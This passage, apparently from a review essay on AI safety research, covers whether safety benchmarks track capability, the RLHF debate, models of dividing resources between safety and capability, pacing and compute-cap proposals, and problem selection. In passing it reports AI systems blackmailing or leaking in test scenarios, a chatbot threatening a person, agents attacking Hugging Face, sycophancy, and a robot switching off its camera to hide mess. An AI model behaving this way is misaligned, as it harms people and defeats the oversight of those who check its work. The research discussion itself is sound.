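Results for agents, which act instead of just answering, are less settled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, were better overall at telling safe records from unsafe ones, with a correlation of 71%. But the correlation between MMLU scores and the share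 of safe records that a model correctly called safe was only 16%. The official R-Judge score is also flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising safe records tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50% in one direction or the other. Samples of four are even less reliable, since two unrelated rankings of four models will have a correlation of 80% or more one time in six.

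They then compared capability with whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse at first, with a correlation of −44% among 21 models, but this weakened to −16% among 40. Within individual companies the correlation averaged −14%, and the results for resisting jailbreaks were similarly mixed. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who made them, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety as well as ability does, although each company had only a few models.

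*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents choose to use dangerous capabilities. It reports a correlation of about 10% between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It uses that rating as a measure of general ability, whereas Ren and colleagues classed the same voting site as an alignment benchmark. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports safety scores from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.48, slightly below DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.52, but one pair of models is not enough to establish whether reasoning improves safety.

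The newer studies broadly support the main finding of "Safetywashing", that many safety benchmarks partly measure capability. They also suggest that more capable models do not reliably behave better. A funder can therefore ask for results from a reasonably large and varied set of models, covering their behaviour as well as the accuracy of their answers.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is hard to classify as safety or capability research because it made chatbots both better behaved and more useful, and so easier to sell. In RLHF, people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons which answers people prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly.

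In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers need a basic method before they can work on harder alignment problems, and that more ambitious ideas, such as debate between models, use the same techniques. He also argued that researchers learn more about how human feedback fails by building RLHF systems than by speculating about them.

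Christiano expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to be a small part of total AI progress, because there were few of them and they were not trying to speed it up. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. He thought ChatGPT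 attracted so much attention mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become.

Much of their disagreement was about which total to compare the $10 billion with. Habryka was using total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka still thought the effect might be larger, because the $10 billion would go more directly into building very powerful systems and because ChatGPT might have started a race between companies.

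There was some evidence on whether RLHF itself made the difference. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that people rated highly and a later version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though other commenters noted that the two versions might have had different training data. A few weeks later Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, which threatened Seth Lazar. Habryka took it as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was "economically unviable". This would be strong evidence if Microsoft had left out RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess.

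The two also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano noted that John Schulman's team, not his own, had probably built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did neither much harm nor much good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a lot. This is true of the commercial benefits of RLHF as well as the safety benefits.

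His defence therefore holds only if safety researchers gained more from the early start than capability researchers did. The downside appears modest, since even the estimate of one to four weeks is for the whole ChatGPT release, and RLHF was only part of that. But both men were guessing, and Christiano was judging his own work. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the later safety research needed RLHF and on whether that research will work on much more capable models.

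Ren and colleagues found that chat models, which developers have fine-tuned after pretraining, were worse calibrated than base models, with RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average. So fine-tuning may make a model better liked but its stated confidence less trustworthy. More capable models were also more sycophantic, but the trend was almost the same in base models, so RLHF is probably not the main cause.

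### Should some safety research stop or stay secret?

Some critics draw a much broader conclusion from cases like RLHF. They argue that most safety research on current models should stop:

1. Companies can sell AI more widely when researchers fix its visible failures.
2. The income pays for more capable models.
3. More capable models will fail in ways that are harder to notice and may be impossible to correct.

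So a researcher who solves a real problem today could make the eventual danger worse.

The first step of the argument is right about some research, such as work on human feedback. But companies have their own reasons to pay for that work, so they would continue it even if every independent safety researcher stopped. The main loss would be research that companies have less reason to do, such as looking for deception or testing whether safeguards fail. The argument is therefore a better reason for charities not to fund product improvements than for safety research to stop.

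Rough arithmetic also counts against stopping safety research. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, and all are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capability research, it would have 10% more people and would probably speed up by less than 10%, since it also depends on compute. The speedup that safety research causes by accident must normally be smaller, say 1%. Over ten years, that would bring dangerous systems forward by about five weeks. Stopping safety research would avoid that speedup, but it would also mean giving up ten years of work on making the systems safe.

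An average like this can hide rare projects with large effects, and RLHF may have been one. It also assumes that the safety research is useful. If none of it will apply to the systems that are dangerous, it is not worth even five weeks. Critics can fairly ask how work on current models will help with later ones. One plausible answer is that scientists often solve hard problems by starting with easier versions. Researchers who study how today's models deceive people may learn how to detect deception in models that are better at it, though nobody can be sure that the methods will still work.

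A less drastic proposal is to continue the research but keep the results secret. This could make sense for a method that would greatly improve models but only slightly improve safety. As a general policy, secrecy has serious drawbacks, because other developers cannot use a safeguard they have never heard of and outsiders cannot look for its flaws. Secrets also leak when employees change jobs, and the company may still use its secret results to build more capable models. In the example above, if secrecy halved the speed of safety research, the equivalent of five years of work would be lost to avoid a speed-up of five weeks.

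It is therefore better to decide case by case whether to publish. A test that reveals deception will usually help other safety researchers much more than it helps anyone build a stronger model. A training method that makes models safer by improving their reasoning is less clear-cut, so its developers should measure its effect on general capabilities before they publish. Sometimes they can release the test and the results but withhold the training recipe. Others could then check whether a model has the problem but would have to find their own fix.

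## How should resources be divided between safety and capability?

The best division depends mainly on how much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the developer and how quickly extra safety work reduces the risk. An invented example shows how these two factors interact.

### A laboratory with 100 units of effort

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of effort. Capability work produces value equal to the square root of the units it gets, so 25 units produce a value of 5 and 100 units produce 10. A catastrophe would reduce value by 100. Its probability is 20% without any safety work and halves with every 10 units of effort put into safety.

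If the laboratory gives *s* units to safety and the rest to capability, the total value is

√(100 − *s*) − 100 × 0.2 × 2^(−*s*/10).

The first term is the value of the capability work, and the second is the expected loss from a catastrophe. Moving one more unit to safety reduces both. The total is highest when the two reductions are equal:

1 / (2√(100 − *s*)) = 20 × (ln 2 / 10) × 2^(−*s*/10).

At *s* = 44 the left side is 0.067 and the right side is 0.066, so the best share for safety is about 44 units.

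Now suppose the laboratory would bear only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, with the rest falling on other people. Its loss would be 10 instead of 100, which makes the right side of the equation ten times smaller. The two sides are then nearly equal at *s* = 14.

| Units for safety | Chance of catastrophe | Value if the laboratory bears the whole loss | Value if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
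| 0 | 20% | −10.0 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 7.6% | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 33 | 2.0% | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 44 | 0.9% | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 80 | 0.1% | 4.4 | 4.5 |

A laboratory that bears a tenth of the loss will therefore choose 14 units, even if it estimates the risk accurately. That leaves a 7.6% chance of catastrophe, about eight times the chance at 44 units.

The best share is not very sensitive to the size of the risk. If the laboratory bears the whole loss, lowering the initial risk from 20% to 10% reduces the best share only from 44 units to 35. As safety work becomes less productive, the best share first rises and then drops to zero. If the risk halves with every 5 units, 28 units are enough. If it takes 20 units to halve the risk, the best share is 62, because the laboratory has to do more work to become reasonably safe. If it takes more than about 277 units, the best share is zero, because safety work achieves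 too little to justify the capability work it displaces. Someone who thinks safety research is difficult could therefore reasonably want either much more of it or none.

### What a race does to safety

The laboratory in the example has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

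A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

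*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
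|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as it can without falling behind the next one. If its lead is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, so it takes large risks when its lead is narrow.

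The danger in this model comes from assuming that cutting safety always makes a team faster and that only the first AI matters. It does not come from pushing harm onto outsiders, since a team that causes a disaster loses everything too. If late entrants can do well by copying the leader, as Askell and colleagues thought possible, the incentive to cut safety is weaker. It is also weaker when *μ* is large, because a team then gains little by taking risks. This is a good argument for safety methods that take developers very little time, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technical approaches that offer little reward for risk-taking.

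The finding about information is a problem for proposals that companies should disclose more, but the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Real companies might, and they would need to know what their rivals were doing to keep to them. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make trust harder.

### How much society should spend

A race model can explain why developers spend too little on safety, but it gives no figure for how much they should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, approached that question as an economist would approach spending on road safety. People can consume all their income now, or spend part of it on lowering the chance that AI kills them. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

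*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180. With a 1% risk and a cautious 0.01 for *η*, the right side is 1.8%.

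Jones then makes the effect of spending more explicit. In the baseline there is a 1% risk of extinction in about ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best annual spending comes to 15.8% of GDP, and it changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
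|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count, as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

As in the hypothetical laboratory, the best amount to spend on safety is highest when safety work is moderately effective. It is lower when the work is very effective, because less is needed, and when the work is ineffective, because spending on it achieves little.

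Because nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters, Jones ran it 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. Zero is best when the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it. In the baseline, for example, the best share falls to zero if the assumed risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

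All but the last row of the table count only people alive today, so the case for large spending depends on an ordinary value for a life and a guess about how well the spending works, not on the astronomical numbers of future people in Bostrom's 2003 paper. The guess is the weak point, because the average of 8.1% partly reflects Jones's choice to treat every level of effectiveness within a wide range as equally likely, and there is no data to test whether that choice is too optimistic.

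The baseline would also cost about $13,000 a year per American, far more than safety researchers could put to good use soon. Jones counts spending on anything that reduces the risk, not just research. In Jones's model, the money comes from consumption, and AI development continues regardless. The results therefore support spending far more on safety than anyone does now, but they don't show that the money should come out of capability research.

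### Where a company should find the compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers who should give up compute so that safety research can have more. Gan's company initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Extra compute for safety can come from customers, who get less service, or from capability research, which slows down.

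The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Danger comes partly from each month people use AI of a given ability, and partly from each step up in ability. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by *e*^(−*S*). Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the danger from then on.

A regulator tries to minimise the chance of a permanent loss of control over AI. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late. If the shares of compute are constant over time and capability research keeps its 50%, these limits allow safety's share to rise from 5% to 14.8%, while customers' share falls to 35.2%.

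Giving safety more of its compute early is better, because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, and customer compute becomes more valuable as models improve. With this early emphasis, taking compute from customers cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research was less than one percentage point better.

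These percentages are less informative than they look, because the number of percentage points saved depends on the assumed initial risk. Gan took the initial 75%, and the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The extra safety work roughly halves the total danger in both cases. If *P* is the chance of catastrophe, the total danger *H* over the period satisfies *P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in one case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the other.

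The halving depends on how productive safety research is. Gan set that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again based on the AI Futures Project's judgment. He also assumed that half of the learning at the initial share needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying the models it already runs. Extra compute speeds up only the other half, with diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% makes learning about a fifth faster overall.

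Another important assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger from the final models instead continued, falling only as safety knowledge grew, 82% of the total danger would come after the takeoff, and the fall from 75% to 51% does not include any of it.

Whether safety research should take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of capability research's chips can serve customers after the takeoff ends. If all of them can, slowing capability research delays a large improvement in service, so taking compute from customers removes more danger per unit of service lost (0.084, against 0.062 for taking it from capability research). If none of them can, finishing the takeoff late loses little service, and capability research becomes the better source, at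 0.111. Customers are the better source when their share of compute after the takeoff is above 63.5%, and capability research is better when it is below that.

The best source of compute for safety research also depends on how compute is initially divided. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier company, which spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip that research gives up, because taking a little from such a large share causes only a short delay. The main result, that the compute should come from customers, may therefore not apply to the companies it is about.

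Cutting the share of compute given to capability research delays progress less than the size of the cut suggests. In the model, the speed of research grows with the square root of its compute, and total compute doubles every six months. A company that cuts this share from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The extra four months give safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but they also prolong the use of risky models. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research would reduce danger less than taking the same amount from customers.

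### A third of the budget

Public proposals have mostly used simpler rules. Gan recounts that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* that at least a third of AI R&D budgets go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026, although a budget also covers salaries, and "ethical use" includes work that Anthropic may not have counted.

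A third is a round number but a plausible share. In Gan's example with constant shares, safety ends up with about 23% of R&D compute. In the invented laboratory, giving safety 33 units produces a value of 6.2, close to the maximum of 6.5, whereas giving it 6 units produces −3.5. If safety work is at all productive and the potential loss is large, raising a very small share matters much more than finding the exact optimum.

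A fixed share for safety has the advantage of growing with the budget, unlike OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. But it does not limit the pace of capability research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on R&D, 6% of it on safety and the remaining $9.4 billion on capability. If it doubles the budget and raises safety's share to a third, capability spending still grows to $13.3 billion. A fixed share also gives companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety, which research on safetywashing suggests would be easy.

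### Amodei's plan to gain time

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is mainly about time. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His other reason for pacing AI development was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

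He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he believed that researchers had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it for alignment. Anthropic had earlier argued that safety research needs capable models, and here the same argument supports slowing down.

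The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might stand in the way.
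3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is fair to the voluntary parts of the plan but weaker against the rest, because Amodei also wanted governments to require evaluators and help set limits.

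*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down.

Critics who want a bigger slowdown have concentrated on how much time the measures would actually gain. In his November essay Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects:

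| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the waiting period applies throughout the takeoff. Lifland also estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other R&D continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. The estimate makes sense because a company that postpones one large run can use the chips and people for other improvements. To gain much time, a slowdown has to reduce the total effort going into capability or make that effort less productive.

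Lifland thinks even a year or two is too short. He thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to raise the field's safety standards, because the strategy also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, so the dispute is partly about whether the better standards make up for this.

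### A cap on capability compute

Dean and Larsen's plan, from the AI Futures Project, would directly limit the compute that companies use for capability R&D. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then move much of it to serving customers and safety research. Dean and Larsen suggest capping capability work at 15% of compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

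Their illustration of a reallocation uses a slightly looser limit of 20%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The rounded figures do not add up to 100%.) Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to serving customers. Even so, if all the other R&D is safety research, safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 37%, which is above the one-third target. A company can therefore raise safety's share of research largely by cutting capability research.

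Gan's formula gives a rough check on the one-year estimate. If capability work's share of compute falls from 66% to 15%, an 18-month takeoff becomes about nine months longer. The 66% is the illustration's total when it includes customer conversations reused for training. Nine months is reasonably close to a year, but this is weak confirmation because the 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project. The delay would be longer if research speed depended more strongly on compute than Gan assumes.

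Dean and Larsen say that a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

The cap also covers mixed work, because Dean and Larsen class any job that improves capabilities as capability work. This includes generating and filtering training data, experimenting with better algorithms, and running a model internally to support any of this work. They admit that they cannot give a crisp definition. They aim to prevent a company from using supposedly harmless compute to make large gains in capability.

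This closes a loophole, but it makes some safety research harder. A training method that makes a model more honest and slightly more capable would have to compete with the company's next product for the same 15%, and the company would probably favour the product. Researchers would have a strong reason to develop methods with no effect on capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, but some useful methods may unavoidably affect it. A small, separately audited allowance for mixed projects might be a better compromise, if the auditors published what they approved.

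### Competition and verification

Any company that moves compute away from capability on its own risks losing customers, investors and researchers to rivals that do not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, which they will have to earn back. Dean and Larsen hope verified accounts would help by letting a company see whether its rivals were holding back too. Verification would remove the fear of being deceived, but a company could still prefer to race.

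Compute is easier to check than researchers' intentions, because chips are physical objects and each can do a limited amount of work. It is hard to find out what that work was for. Mills reports that companies now run thousands of partly autonomous agents, which makes checking them in real time extremely difficult. Mills also reports that some evaluators have close ties to the industry they assess.

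Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat. A company might use chips outside the audited system, or describe capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "non-capabilities" category with each report, and putting the figures in documents where false statements carry legal liability. With further safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% for capability could be using 21%, still far below the 64% in their example.

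## What makes a safety problem ready for research?

A common way to choose safety problems is to compare their importance (how much harm a solution would prevent), neglectedness (how little work the problem gets now) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). This helps find problems where one more researcher would be valuable. But researchers also need somewhere to start and a way to tell whether an idea has worked, and some important, neglected problems lack both.

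### The three-factor formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014, according to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's *ITN framework*. The formula defines the factors as:

Importance = good done / % of the problem solved

Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

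Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person

When someone multiplies the three, "% of the problem solved" cancels because it is on the bottom of one fraction and the top of another. So does "% increase in resources". That leaves

Importance × Tractability × Neglectedness = good done / extra person.

Suppose 50 people work on a problem that will otherwise do 1,000 units of harm, so solving 1% of it prevents 10 units. If 10% more people would solve another 0.5% of the problem, its tractability is 0.05. One more person is a 2% increase, which prevents about 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 unit of harm. If 500 people already worked on the problem and its tractability were the same, one more would prevent only 0.1 units.

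Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it is a prediction, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The organisation once scored tractability by general impression, but now asks what share of the problem people would solve if they doubled the resources. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* puts that share at 10% to 100% for an easy problem and perhaps 1% for a slow one.

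The formula is most useful when each extra person adds less than the one before. If every person solved the same amount until nothing was left, the number of people already working wouldn't matter. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing it with "leverage", which measures how existing work changes the value of extra work and also covers fields where returns are constant or rising.

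People can also change the answer by defining the problem more narrowly or broadly. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look more pressing than a broad one, such as global health. Similarly, "detecting lies in a chatbot's answers" will often score better than "alignment", although it is part of alignment.

### The ratings of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues rated each of their 12 problems from one to three on each factor:

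| Score | Importance: progress reduces the risk of... | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | catastrophes | Among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | A large effort would probably not achieve much yet |
| 2 | potential permanent catastrophes, directly | Gets some attention, or neighbouring problems get plenty | Researchers can expect steady progress |
| 3 | more plausible permanent catastrophes, directly | Few papers at leading conferences | A large effort would achieve a lot, starting with easy gains |

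Four of the problems show how much the ratings differ:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| ML for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Adversarial robustness means resisting deliberate attacks. Value clarification means building systems that help people reason about unsettled ethical questions, so that developers are less likely to give AI the wrong goals.

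Hendrycks and colleagues did not multiply the ratings, which they called a rough sketch. The formula needs quantities, but these ratings only put problems in order. A problem rated 3 for neglectedness may have a hundredth as many researchers as one rated 1. As an example of how large such gaps can be, 80,000 Hours says the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming.

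For this reason 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying them. It is reasonably confident in a difference of four points, or a hundredfold, and treats three points or fewer as closer to a tie. Products of 18 and 4 would be only 1.3 points apart on that scale.

The order of the products is unreliable too. Anomaly detection and cybersecurity tie at 18 only if one step in importance is worth the same as one step in neglectedness. If the step in importance means three times as much harm and the step in neglectedness means a tenth as many researchers, cybersecurity is about three times better. Value clarification outscores adversarial robustness by 6 to 4, but a tractability score of 1 may mean that extra work would achieve almost nothing, in which case the true figure is close to zero. The scores also overlap,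 because easy gains often remain where few people have looked for them, so the same fact can raise both the neglectedness and tractability scores.

Even perfect ratings would only be a guide to where the next researcher should work, not where everyone should. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded if the whole community followed the ratings. Suppose that 20 people work on problem A and 100 on problem B, and that one more person adds 200/*n* units of value on A or 100/*n* on B, where *n* is the number already working on that problem. A newcomer adds 10 units on A and only 1 on B. But if everyone moved to A, the next person there would add only about 1.7, and nobody would be left on B. The best split is 80 on A and 40 on B, where a newcomer adds 2.5 to either, so 60 people should move from B to A.

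Some of the ratings are now out of date, as Hendrycks and colleagues expected. In 2021 they found very little deep learning research on cybersecurity. AI agents can now exploit flaws in real software, so its 3 for neglectedness is hard to defend and its 2 for importance looks low. They gave two alignment problems, value learning and proxy gaming (exploiting the gap between a measure and its purpose), a 2 for neglectedness. Arb Research estimated in its third annual review of technical AI safety that by 2025 more than 500 full-time-equivalent people were adjusting models' behaviour through further training on their outputs, so that work is no longer short of people inside companies.

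Value clarification got a 1 for tractability, and the 2021 paper suggested starting with a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, much as others were then building systems for the mathematics olympiad. Models have since gone far beyond olympiad mathematics, so lack of ability is now a weaker reason for the low score, though the lack of agreed answers in ethics is as strong a reason as it was then. The ratings for adversarial robustness have held up better. Researchers had already given it a lot of attention by 2021, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still lists it among the challenges that nobody has fully solved.

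### What a researcher needs in order to start

Tractability is a forecast for a whole field, while readiness is about whether a competent researcher could begin now and learn fairly soon whether an idea helps. A ready problem has four things:

1. **A stated failure.** Researchers can describe what goes wrong precisely enough to recognise it.
2. **A measurable stand-in.** Present models show the failure, or something close to it, in a test that others can repeat.
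3. **A baseline to beat.** There is a simple existing method whose score a new one has to improve on.
4. **No conceptual bottleneck.** Researchers know what a solution would have to do, even if they don't know how to build it.

An experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 meets all four conditions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The failure is that the agent may learn from signals that are easy to check but miss what a person cares about, because the person can't check everything it does. As a stand-in, researchers let the agent see its reward in only a random 10% of its attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The baseline is an ordinary agent that ignores the other 90%. A good method would use those attempts too, and learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward.

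Hendrycks and Mazeika write that good datasets and benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable, and can attract many researchers. But a benchmark cannot resolve a problem's conceptual difficulties. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that researchers working on value clarification could train a model to predict the influence of past philosophy papers. Anyone could score such a model, but a high score might only show that it had learned which ideas become fashionable.

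Readiness also matters more for some researchers than for others. Hendrycks and colleagues think newcomers may do more good on popular, "shovel-ready" problems than on problems that still have conceptual bottlenecks. A senior researcher with secure funding is better placed to work on a bottleneck.

### Five problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the best-known attempt to find problems that were ready. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios about superintelligence and could become needlessly speculative. They looked for problems that researchers could study with the machine learning of the time and that would matter more as systems improved. By an accident they meant a case where a designer had some task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated each problem with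 an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object |
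| Safe exploration | Learning requires trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The training data differ from the real setting | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office |

**Side effects** turned out to be much harder to prevent than the vase example suggests. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking a vase but cannot list everything else it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the room, but saw that the robot would then try to stop people from changing it. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot did nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot carrying a heavy box may drop it if it suddenly stops acting.

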